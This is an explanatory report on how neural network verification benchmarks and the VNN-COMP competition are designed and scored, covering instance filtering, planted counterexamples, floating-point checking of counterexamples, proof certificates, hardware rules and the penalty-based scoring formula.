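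Removing refuted instances also makes it harder to catch an unsound verifier. If nearly every remaining property holds, a program that always answers "holds" will rarely be wrong. The ViT proposers warn that their benchmark may not reveal soundness problems. In 2026 the verifier ACT reported that all 200 ViT properties hold, taking between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds on each. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123 and needed more than a minute for some of them. ACT may be right, but no tool found a counterexample on this benchmark, so readers cannot tell from these results whether ACT is very good or unsound.

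To help catch tools with faulty proof procedures, the CIFAR-100 proposers kept some instances with known counterexamples, around 18% of the total. The safeguard is limited because these counterexamples are easy to find. Five tools, including a deliberately simple one, each found 33. Many verifiers start with an attack, so a tool with a faulty proof procedure may find the counterexample before it runs that procedure. Planted counterexamples that attacks tend to miss are a better test.

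An instance can have a counterexample that an attack fails to find. The ml4acopf proposers adjusted their regions and violation limits until a simple gradient attack failed, but in 2026 three tools each refuted six of the 69 instances.

The other part of the filter, which removes whatever a basic method can prove, could favour some verifiers over others. The α,β-CROWN team filtered its ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks with CROWN, the method its own verifier builds on, or a close relative of CROWN. The filter by itself works against CROWN, although it might seem to favour α,β-CROWN. Suppose CROWN proves 60 of 100 properties, while a rival proves 50 of those 60 and five others. CROWN leads by 60 to 55 on the full set, but the rival leads by 5 to 0 if we remove everything that CROWN proves.

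Two other factors have the opposite effect. α,β-CROWN adds optimised bounds and branch-and-bound to CROWN, so the filter leaves the problems that those additions are meant to solve. The team also trained the CIFAR-100 networks with CROWN, which probably makes linear bounds tighter on them and so helps every tool that uses such bounds. Finding out which effect is larger would require running the same tools on the unfiltered images.

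König's study suggests that a benchmark can separate tools without filtering out easy instances. On the ReLU networks, 54% of the MNIST instances and 53% of the CIFAR-10 instances were solved by at least one GPU-based verifier but not by all of them. König wants a benchmark to be representative (about as hard as real problems) and diverse (covering a wide range of difficulty). Filtering out easy instances makes a benchmark less representative, but keeping them takes more computing time. The full study used about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time.

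TLL Verify Bench uses random properties instead of a filter. Each property compares a network's single output with a random number. The proposer aimed for the number to fall inside the network's output range half the time, and a counterexample always exists when it does. When the number falls outside the range, the direction of the comparison, also chosen at random, determines whether the property holds. About three quarters of the instances should therefore have counterexamples, but in 2026 the tools refuted only 12 of 32 and proved the other 20.

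### Time limits as part of the design

The time limits for all instances in a benchmark may total at most six hours (21,600 seconds), so a proposer who wants more instances must give each one less time. Several proposers divided the full six hours among their instances, which is why the limit per instance is 20 seconds for safeNLP and 116 seconds for ACAS Xu. Some benchmarks exceed the six-hour limit, however. Ladner and colleagues list totals of 15 hours for LinearizeNN and 11.5 hours for ml4acopf.

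A benchmark may deliberately set a short time limit to reward fast verification, as CORA does with an average of 30 seconds per instance. Results from such a benchmark are weak evidence of which tool would perform best if left running overnight.

### Sampling by difficulty: Challenging Certified Training

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen used measured running times to select the instances of Challenging Certified Training, a new benchmark in 2026. Certified training adjusts a network during training so that its robustness is easier to prove. Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way, four for CIFAR-10 and two for TinyImageNet, and then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out.

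That is only 5%, but it can be enough to make it unclear which network is more robust. For CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved the standard network correct and robust on 66.0% of images and timed out on 6.6%. For a wider version, it proved 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. The true figure is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one, so either could be more robust.

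Kaulen grouped the queries by running time and drew the same number from each group for every network:

| α,β-CROWN's time in the trial run | Instances per network | Instances in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |
| no answer within 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |

Queries that timed out make up 30% of the benchmark, compared with 5% of the original queries. This leaves room for tools to improve, while weaker tools can still solve queries from the easier groups. In the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes per instance, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances and the next two tools solved 33 and 20.

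Difficulty here means difficulty for α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration. The last group contains only problems on which α,β-CROWN failed, so the group puts that verifier at a disadvantage against tools with different weaknesses. Running several verifiers in the trial and grouping instances by the fastest time would reduce this bias, but Kaulen's trial already took 60,000 queries with a single tool.

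### Making new problems from old ones

Proposers can also generate harder problems from existing ones. An early generator, GDVB (2020), starts from a seed problem and systematically varies features that affect verifiers, such as the number of layers and units. It trains the new networks to imitate the original, a process called distillation. Comparing results across these networks shows which features slow down each tool, which is harder to learn from a collection of networks taken from other sources. Li and Nguyen object to retraining and distillation in general because they take a lot of computation and need training data that may not be available. The new network also computes a different function, so the correct answer for the old one may no longer apply.

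Li and Nguyen's generator, ReluSplitter, changes a network's structure but not its outputs by replacing stable ReLUs with equivalent groups of units that include unstable ones. A ReLU is stable if it is always active or always inactive across the input region. Stable ReLUs are easy for a verifier to handle, and only unstable ones force it to approximate or split.

In their example, a unit computes n = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), with x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The value inside the ReLU lies between 3 and 7, so the unit is always active. ReluSplitter picks a number in that range, here 4.5, and replaces the unit with three others:

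a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5)
b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 3.5)
n′ = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

At x₁ = x₂ = 1, a is 0 and b is 1.5, so n′ = 3. At x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2, a is 2.5 and b is 0, so n′ = 7. The original unit also gives 3 and 7, and Li and Nguyen prove that the two versions agree on every input. But the value inside a now ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and the value inside b from −2.5 to 1.5, so both units are unstable.

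This slows a verifier down. Suppose a property requires n − x₁ − x₂ to be at most 1.5. In the original network the difference is always 1, and linear bounds prove the property at once. In the new network, the best separate linear bounds on a and b show only that the difference is at most 1.94, so the verifier has to split the problem at x₁ + x₂ = 3.5. The difference is then exactly 1 on both sides.

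The full example network goes from two unstable units to four, so the number of on-off combinations rises from 4 to 16. Since a and b can never both be active, a verifier that detected the pattern could skip many of these combinations, or merge a and b back into one unit. So a tool could become better at ReluSplitter problems without becoming better at verifying ordinary networks.

Li and Nguyen tested the method on problems that verifiers could already solve quickly. The table shows the extra running time on 41 MNIST_FC instances as a multiple of the original time, so a value of 1 means the verifier took twice as long. NeuralSAT combines bounds with a search procedure from SMT solvers, and Marabou is an SMT-based verifier.

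| Verifier | Median | Mean | Maximum | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0.10 | 11.61 | 148.78 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 0.29 | 5.39 | 65.16 | 0 |
| nnenum | 3.73 | 6.49 | 53.66 | 1 |
| Marabou | 0.72 | 5.59 | 19.04 | 13 |

The means are much higher than the medians because many of the instances were so easy that loading the program took most of the time. The time limit also caps the slowdown, which makes Marabou look better than it is. Its mean is moderate, but it failed on almost a third of the instances.

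Splitting also makes a network bigger, so Li and Nguyen built control networks with the same number of added units but no added instability. On MNIST_FC, the added size accounted for little of the slowdown. But on a set of residual networks, α,β-CROWN's mean slowdown was 3.05 on the controls and 6.23 on the ReluSplitter versions, so instability explains only about half of the slowdown there.

The rewritten problem has the same correct answer as the original, so if the original's answer is unknown, the rewritten problem's is too. The method makes problems harder only by adding unstable units. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances of the ReluSplitter benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten problems. NeuralSAT, which Nguyen also co-develops, solved 108.

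### When a benchmark stops separating tools

A benchmark is saturated when the tools solve nearly all of it and so hardly differ in their results. To help find such benchmarks, Kaulen entered a deliberately basic verifier, SuperSimple, in 2026. It runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then a version of CROWN that optimises its bounds, and returns "unknown" if none of these settles the question. It never splits a problem into cases. If SuperSimple solves almost all of a benchmark, that benchmark is of little use for measuring progress in more advanced methods.

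SuperSimple finished ninth of 13 in the regular track, but its results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Instances | Solved by the best tool | Solved by SuperSimple | Tools that solved every instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 150 | 150 | 149 | 1 |
| CORA | 180 | 152 | 147 | 0 |
| Distribution shift | 72 | 72 | 61 | 6 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 1,080 | 823 | 2 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 92 | 3 |
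| ReluSplitter | 120 | 120 | 52 | 2 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 60 | 15 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 33 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 178 | 35 | 0 |

The malware benchmark is the clearest case of saturation, with seven tools solving at least 146 of its 150 instances. If its smallest network is the single linear layer that Robinette and colleagues describe, linear bounds are exact on a third of the benchmark, so any tool that uses them should solve that third.

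On CORA, SuperSimple solved 147 instances, within five of the best tool, which left 28 unsolved. Most of these 147 were easy to refute, since 126 of SuperSimple's answers were counterexamples. The benchmark therefore has many easy problems, some that are very hard to solve within 30 seconds, and few in between.

A benchmark can be saturated even if SuperSimple does poorly on it. On LinearizeNN, SuperSimple solved only a quarter of the instances, but nine other tools solved all of them. Splitting probably made the difference, since the networks have only four inputs and the input space is easy to divide into smaller regions. The benchmark can still test whether a tool splits problems well enough, but it can no longer rank the nine tools that solved every instance.

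SuperSimple proved no instances on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet and returned only counterexamples. The filters had already removed the instances that plain CROWN could prove, but that may not fully explain the result. SuperSimple also optimises its bounds, and it ran without a GPU, so on a faster machine it might have proved some of the remaining instances within the 100-second limit.

Kaulen also intended SuperSimple to show how much a user can verify without expert knowledge or expensive hardware, and to expose wasted time in more complicated tools. On one TinyImageNet instance, for example, SuperSimple found a counterexample in 0.44 seconds, while NeuralSAT took 25.8 and NNV took 52.

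Even when some tools still fail on a benchmark, only a few of its instances may distinguish the best tools. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved the same 15 of the 18 VGG-16 instances, so their ranking depends on the other three. α,β-CROWN solved all three, Vibecheck solved one, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved none. α,β-CROWN needed more than 1,000 seconds for each of these three, but less than 27 seconds for each of the other 15.

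Saturated benchmarks can still expose errors. Two tools solved all of safeNLP, but 86 of NeuralSAT's answers and 54 of nnenum's were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Old benchmarks also allow comparisons between tools from different years, which is difficult if the problems keep changing. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions include scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

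## Problems with known answers and the checking of counterexamples

For most competition instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. The organisers can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it and seeing whether it violates the property, but a claim that the property holds gives them no input to run. The figures that Ladner and colleagues give for the regular track in 2026 add up to 24,380 credited answers across the 13 tools, of which 13,202 (54%) were claims that the property holds.

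### How the competition settles disagreements

When two tools disagree, the competition requires the one that reports a violation to prove it with a counterexample. If the counterexample passes the organisers' check, the other tool's "unsat" (no violation) answer counts as wrong and loses far more points than a right answer earns. If the counterexample fails, the "unsat" answer stands.

This rule is easy to apply, but it catches a false "unsat" only when another tool finds a counterexample. Suppose a property fails in one tiny corner of a region with thousands of dimensions, and no tool finds that corner. A verifier that "proves" the property because of a bug earns full points, while a verifier without the bug that returns "unknown" earns none. If all the tools make the same mistake, they all earn full points. This can happen because the tools share components. For example, α,β-CROWN and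 SuperSimple both compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library.

The rule also lets tools that don't attempt a proof score as well as those that do. SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples points from the region and searches around the most extreme outputs. If the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation, it returns "unsat". Das describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 SobolBox got full marks on LinearizeNN and TLL Verify Bench, with 79 "unsat" answers across the two. Several other tools reached the same totals, so the answers were probably right.

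### SoundnessBench: counterexamples that attacks miss

If the organisers know the right answer, they can catch a false proof without comparing it with another tool's result. But counterexamples that attacks find easily, like those kept in CIFAR-100, are a weak test. SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed, contains counterexamples designed to evade standard attacks such as projected gradient descent.

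The idea of planting a counterexample comes from a 2024 paper by Xingjian Zhou and others, *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*. They pick a point in each region and train the network to give a wrong answer there and the right answer at the points an attack finds. They therefore know that the region contains a counterexample, but gradient-based attacks tend to miss it. They used these networks to find bugs in established verifiers.

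In the 2025 competition, all 50 SoundnessBench instances had counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 and returned "unsat" on another 12, while CORA found none and returned "unsat" on 18. Going by the benchmark's design, all 30 "unsat" answers were wrong. But the organisers scored answers by the usual rule for disagreements, not by the known answers, and all 30 "unsat" answers earned points in the version of the results with an exact check. NeuralSAT scored 84 out of 100 on the benchmark and CORA scored 36. Kaulen and colleagues said future competitions would explore using known answers as ground truth, and the 2026 report still lists this as a plan.

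The 2026 version has 60 instances and two networks, and only some of the instances have planted counterexamples:

| Verifier | Accepted "unsat" answers | Accepted counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

The mixture is a better test. When every instance had a counterexample, developers could avoid all errors by turning off their proof procedure for this benchmark. Now, doing that would also prevent them from proving the 14 properties that seem to hold. CORA gave 18 false "unsat" answers the year before and no wrong answers this time.

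The counterexamples are hard to find, since PyRAT found only 7 of at least 45. α,β-CROWN found the most in both years, but its developers also built the benchmark and know how the counterexamples were hidden. In the "wrong answers" column, Ladner and colleagues count false proofs together with missing or invalid counterexamples, so NeuralSAT's eight errors may not all be false proofs.

### SAT ReLU: logic formulas as networks

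The known answers in SAT ReLU come from logical formulas. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, and turned each into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". It is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

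Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the encoding. It works for clauses of any length, so two variables are enough to show it. Take the formula

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂)

which is true when exactly one variable is true. The network's inputs x₁ and x₂ can take any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Each clause gets one ReLU unit, which returns 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

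c₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
c₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The first output is y₁ = 1 − c₁ − c₂, which equals 1 only if both clauses are true. This isn't enough by itself, because the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, both units return 0 and y₁ = 1, although "half true" is not a valid assignment. A second output detects such inputs:

y₂ = [x₁ − ReLU(2x₁ − 1)] + [x₂ − ReLU(2x₂ − 1)]

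Each bracket is 0 when its variable is 0 or 1, and positive in between. Under the property file, a counterexample must have y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

| x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | no |

The right answer is therefore "sat". To make the formula unsatisfiable, we can add the clauses (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂), with units ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Each of the four assignments now makes one clause false. Only the point (0.5, 0.5) still gives y₁ = 1, and y₂ rules it out, so the right answer becomes "unsat".

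Larger formulas with known answers are easy to generate. For a satisfiable one, Manino and colleagues choose an assignment and then add random clauses that it satisfies. For an unsatisfiable one, they start from the contradiction "x₁ and not x₁" and repeatedly replace a clause C with two clauses, "C or x" and "C or not x", which together mean the same as C. Replacing both "x₁" and "not x₁" this way, with x₂ as the added variable, gives the four clauses above.

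In 2026 four tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright) solved all 100 instances. Eight tools found all 50 counterexamples, so these are much easier to find than the ones in SoundnessBench and less likely to expose a faulty proof procedure. The unsatisfiable half is harder, and there NNV and n2v proved no properties and ACT proved one. The networks have only one hidden layer, so the benchmark can't reveal bugs in a tool's handling of convolutions or attention.

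### NeuroCodeBench 2.0: known answers for network code

SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU describe networks as ONNX files, which do not specify the order in which a computer adds the numbers. Manino and colleagues therefore built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 short C programs that contain anything from a single activation function to a whole network. The property to be verified holds for 450 programs and fails for 462. The benchmark is for software verifiers, which analyse program code and account for the rounding of each operation.

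Rounding can change the right answer to a verification problem. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. A correct proof over the real numbers that SoftSign never decreases therefore doesn't hold for the program.

Manino and colleagues established the answers in several ways:

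| Programs | Number | How they know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and activation functions | 115 | tested every possible 32-bit input |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | tested every 32-bit input in the range |
| Single layers, SAT ReLU networks and two other designed types | 370 | built the program to have a known answer |
| Networks from VNN-COMP | 331 | replayed counterexamples, and otherwise relied on VNN-COMP verifiers |

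The designed types include networks whose output never changes by more than the Euclidean distance the input moves. If such a network has four inputs and each may change by up to 0.1, the input moves by at most 0.2, so the output changes by at most 0.2. A property that allows this much change is therefore known to hold without running a verifier.

The VNN-COMP programs have the weakest ground truth. For the 125 whose properties supposedly hold, Manino and colleagues had to trust verifiers that reason about real numbers. They could check the other 208 by running the C code on the known counterexamples, and for 2 of these, no counterexample still violated the property. This suggests that rounding rarely changes the answer, at least on small networks with counterexamples that weren't chosen for violating the property only narrowly.

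The benchmark exposed many errors in software verifiers. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them, allowing 15 minutes per program. CBMC gave the most correct answers (371) but also 121 wrong ones, while Pinaka gave 115 correct and 82 wrong. Nearly all the errors were false alarms, and many came from programs that call C's mathematical library, whose functions the tools did not model properly. When the researchers supplied code for these functions, almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong answers disappeared.

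ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, shows how useful known answers can be. Its 2022 and 2023 versions contained a bug in a general-purpose proof method, and nobody noticed it until the first version of NeuroCodeBench came out. On the current benchmark, ESBMC gave 295 wrong answers before the fix and none in its 2024 version.

Software verifiers cannot yet replace neural network verifiers. CBMC was the only software verifier to solve any of the VNN-COMP programs, and it solved 80 of 331, although the networks in them have at most 512 hidden units.

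### When a counterexample depends on the machine

Rounding also affects the checking of counterexamples. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. If the computer does the subtraction first, the result is 1. Processors and graphics cards add the thousands of terms in a network layer in different orders, so they can produce slightly different outputs for the same input.

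While preparing the 2025 results, the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Wu (2025) told the participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the organisers had decided to publish two sets of results. In one set, a counterexample had to violate the property with no margin of error when the organisers replayed it. The other allowed an error of 10⁻⁶.

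One might expect the tolerance to reduce the number of wrong answers, but it increased them:

| Verifier | Wrong answers, exact check | Wrong answers, with tolerance | Source of the extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom |

The extra errors are all "unsat" answers, which are easier to prove wrong when more counterexamples are accepted. The totals for the regular track are the same in both sets of results, so no tool gained or lost credit there for its own counterexamples. Counterexamples that were valid only within the tolerance seem to have earned points either way, but they refuted other tools' answers only when the organisers allowed the tolerance.

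As a result, the exact check gave credit for contradictory answers. On safeNLP, which has 1,080 instances, SobolBox got credit for 795 "unsat" answers and α,β-CROWN for 647 counterexamples. These add up to 1,442, so both tools got credit for opposite answers on at least 362 instances. With the tolerance, 382 of SobolBox's answers were counted as wrong. SobolBox only samples points, so it had probably missed the counterexamples.

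NNV's result on CIFAR-100 changed even more. It returned "unsat" on 190 of 200 instances and came first under the exact check, although α,β-CROWN was credited with counterexamples to 29 instances. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's answers were wrong and its score fell from 100 to zero. This dropped it from fifth place overall to sixth, behind nnenum, and no other rank changed. NNV's developers had added a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false answers.

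But a tolerance can also make a correct proof count as wrong. The one-input network from the first section has a maximum output of exactly 0.6, so if the property file defines a counterexample as an input with y ≥ 0.6000005, "unsat" is correct. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, however, x = 0.7 counts as a counterexample, because its output of 0.6 is within 10⁻⁶ of the threshold. The organisers would then be scoring the tools on a slightly different property from the one in the file.

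### The 2026 rule

For 2026 the organisers stopped treating a counterexample's input and output alike. The input must lie inside the region, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX files, and check the output. If the output misses the conditions by at most 10⁻⁴, the counterexample is classed as "correct with tolerance". It earns full points but can't be used to mark another tool's "unsat" answer as wrong.

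Suppose a counterexample needs an input of at most 0.6 and an output of at least 0. The rule works as follows:

| Input | Output on replay | Earns points | Refutes "unsat" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.00003 | yes | yes |
| 0.59 | −0.00003 | yes | no |
| 0.59 | −0.002 | no | no |
| 0.60000001 | 0.5 | no | no |

The last row can surprise developers, because many decimal numbers have no exact 32-bit version. The closest 32-bit number to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. If the upper limit is 0.1 and a tool's search ends on that limit, the point it reports may be just outside the region.

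This may explain NeuralSAT's and nnenum's errors on safeNLP in 2026. Neither tool made any errors on that benchmark in 2025 under either check. NeuralSAT's 86 errors and 573 accepted counterexamples add up to 659, three fewer than the 662 instances that α,β-CROWN refuted. Both competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code. These facts suggest that most of the errors were real counterexamples with tiny faults in the input, although Ladner and colleagues don't give a cause. NeuralSAT solved 89% of safeNLP but scored zero on it.

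Agate, a new tool by David Shriver, finished last with zero points because a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. The organisers counted 955 wrong answers. Of these, 661 were on safeNLP, so Agate probably recognised nearly every instance there that had a counterexample. These errors are little evidence of whether its proofs are sound.

The rule doesn't settle every close case, because ONNX Runtime also rounds, and a different version or processor could move an output across the boundary. Fixing the version makes the result repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result still depends on the software. The processor also varies between tools, because the organisers replay each tool's counterexamples on the type of machine its team chose.

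Tools can still earn points for contradictory answers on the same instance. The extended track's cruise-control benchmark has 50 instances. α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each got credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 + 17 = 51, at least one instance earned points for both answers. Either α,β-CROWN's proof is wrong or the counterexample is only a near miss, and the rule can't determine which.

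Rounding on replay can also push an output across the boundary when a verifier has correctly proved the property over the real numbers. The verifier's "unsat" answer then counts as wrong. Verifiers can guard against this by widening their bounds to allow for rounding, but they then prove fewer properties. PyRAT's developers say that their tool widens its bounds in this way when it runs on a CPU.

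### Proofs that another program can check

All these rules test an "unsat" answer only indirectly, by looking for a counterexample. A direct test would require the verifier to output a proof that a separate, much simpler program could check.

The one-input network from the first section shows how this works. With b = ReLU(x − 0.5), a counterexample to y > 0 for x from 0 to 1 would need

x − b + 0.1 ≤ 0

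The proof splits into two cases, depending on whether the second ReLU is active. For each case, it lists constraints and their multipliers, which are all 1 here. The checker multiplies each constraint by its multiplier and adds the results.

| Case | Constraints to add | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Active, so b = x − 0.5 | x − b + 0.1 ≤ 0 and b − x + 0.5 ≤ 0 | 0.6 ≤ 0 |
| Inactive, so b = 0 | x − b + 0.1 ≤ 0, b ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0 | 0.1 ≤ 0 |

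Both sums are false statements, so neither case has a solution. The checker also confirms that the two cases cover every possibility and that the constraints come from the network. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints like these has no solution. The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding errors in the verifier can't make it accept a false proof.

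For a larger network, the proof is a tree of cases with one set of multipliers for the case at the end of each branch, so it can become very long. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. If each contributes about three constraints, one case needs up to 900 multipliers, and a search that ends in 100,000 cases needs up to 90 million. Verifiers that settle most properties with few splits would produce much shorter proofs.

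In 2022 Omri Isac and others added proofs of this kind to the SMT-based verifier Marabou. They reported that producing them took little extra time on aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Those networks are small, so the result doesn't show how much time proofs would add for an image classifier with millions of parameters. Ladner and colleagues cite this work and two more recent papers on proof production, one by NeuralSAT's developers and another that two of the competition's organisers helped to write.

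The organisers call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal and don't explain the delay, but there are some clear obstacles. The competition has no standard format for proofs, as it does for counterexamples. The 2026 regular track would have produced more than 13,000 proofs to check, and the organisers already describe running all the tools as expensive. Tools such as SobolBox, which have no proof to submit, would lose all their "unsat" points.

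The checker must also be trustworthy. The International Competition on Software Verification penalises answers without a valid proof, but Manino and colleagues point out that it checks those proofs with other software verifiers, which can also be wrong. They therefore scored their own tests against known answers. A checker that only adds up linear constraints could be much simpler, but it would cover only part of the suite. For benchmarks with other nonlinear operations, such as ml4acopf, the checker would also need rules for bounding each one.

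## Hardware, time limits and points

The VNN-COMP organisers run every verifier themselves, under rules meant to give all tools an equal chance. Each rule equalises one thing, such as the price of the computer or the time allowed per problem, but leaves other differences in place. A scoring formula then turns each tool's answers into a single number.

### Machines of equal cost

Each team chooses one of three types of computer, which the organisers rent from Amazon Web Services:

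| Machine | Virtual processors | Memory | GPU | Tools that chose it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none | 3 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 10 |
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 0 |

*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) puts the price of these machines at around three dollars an hour. The rule gives each tool the same budget but can't give them all the same computing power, because some methods run much faster on a GPU and others gain nothing from one. NNV, for example, uses the GPU only for its probabilistic method, and to have one, its developers accepted half as many processors for all the other methods.

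The equal price covers only the machine. In 2026, six of the 13 tools also needed a licence for MATLAB or the commercial optimisation solver Gurobi on at least some benchmarks.

Each instance also gets the whole machine to itself, which can put CPU tools at a disadvantage. As König points out, a CPU tool can work on a separate query on each processor, while a GPU tool uses the full GPU for one query. Suppose a CPU tool needs 60 seconds per instance on one processor, and a GPU tool needs 5 seconds. With 64 processors and enough memory, the CPU tool could finish 64 instances in about a minute, while the GPU tool would take more than five. But in a competition with a limit of 20 seconds per instance, the CPU tool would fail on all 64 unless it could split a single query across processors.

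### Time limits and start-up time

Each instance has its own time limit, which is the same for every tool. In 2026, LinearizeNN and ml4acopf exceeded the six-hour cap, so tools had an average of 15 minutes per instance on LinearizeNN and 10 on ml4acopf, instead of the 6 and 5 minutes the cap would allow. The extra time helps slow tools on these two benchmarks but doesn't give the benchmarks more weight in the final score.

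Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that when each query has its own time limit, a tool does best to keep trying until time runs out. A user with thousands of queries would rather have a tool that recognises hopeless cases and moves on. Brix and colleagues suggest a single time limit for the whole benchmark, which would reward tools for giving up early on such cases.

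Before a verifier starts work, it has to load software libraries and perhaps reserve a GPU. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) says this can take about five seconds, while some ACAS Xu properties take less than a second to verify. The organisers therefore run each tool on trivial networks, treat its shortest time as its start-up time, and adjust its time limits accordingly. In 2026 the start-up times ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. Without the correction, ACT would have had about nine of safeNLP's 20 seconds to work on the problem.

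Müller and colleagues justify the correction by noting that users typically start a tool once and then check many properties, but Brix and colleagues call the measurement flawed and noisy. Measuring on trivial networks also misses the extra time a tool needs to load a large model.

Restarting the tool for every instance also wastes time. α,β-CROWN takes 5.6 seconds to start, which adds up to about 1.7 hours over safeNLP's 1,080 instances. If tools received all the properties in one batch, they would start only once and could reuse parts of earlier proofs. Brix and colleagues proposed this in 2023, and Ladner and colleagues still list it as an idea for future competitions.

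### Settings and installation

Teams must fix their settings before they see the final instances, but this rule works only if a benchmark can produce new instances. The organisers encouraged proposers to supply a script to generate them in 2021 and made random instances mandatory in 2022. But the ten ACAS Xu properties have been public since 2017, so teams know them all in advance.

Teams also have to supply scripts that install their tool and obtain any licences. In 2021 the organisers ran these scripts by hand and often had to debug them with the teams. Since 2022 an automated system has run them on a newly rented machine. Teams could use this system to test their tools for free as often as they liked, so small teams had the same access to the final hardware as large ones.

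The cost of these runs has grown with the competition. In 2026 the organisers published the evaluation software so that teams can test on their own servers first. They acknowledge that this assumes every team has access to a server.

### How answers become a score

Each correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer costs 150 points, and "unknown", a crash or a timeout earns nothing. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. For a tool with c correct and w wrong answers:

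points = 10c − 150w
score = 100 × points / (points of the best tool)

A tool that gives 60 correct answers and 1 wrong one earns 600 − 150 = 450 points. If the best tool has 800 points, the first tool's score is 100 × 450 / 800 = 56.25. Without the wrong answer, it would have scored 75.

In 2026, one wrong answer put CORA behind PyRAT on SAT ReLU. CORA gave 99 correct answers and 1 wrong one, which left it with 840 points and a score of 84. PyRAT solved 89 instances with no errors and scored 89.

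One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only when the chance of being right is above 15/16, or about 94%. The penalty discourages wild guesses, but a tool that is right 98% of the time still gains by answering without a proof.

The results also show a score of zero for any tool with negative points, so errors beyond a certain number don't lower its score. NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for 963 correct answers on safeNLP, but 65 errors would have been enough to bring its score to zero, so the other 21 of its 86 errors made no difference.

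### The effect of equal weights

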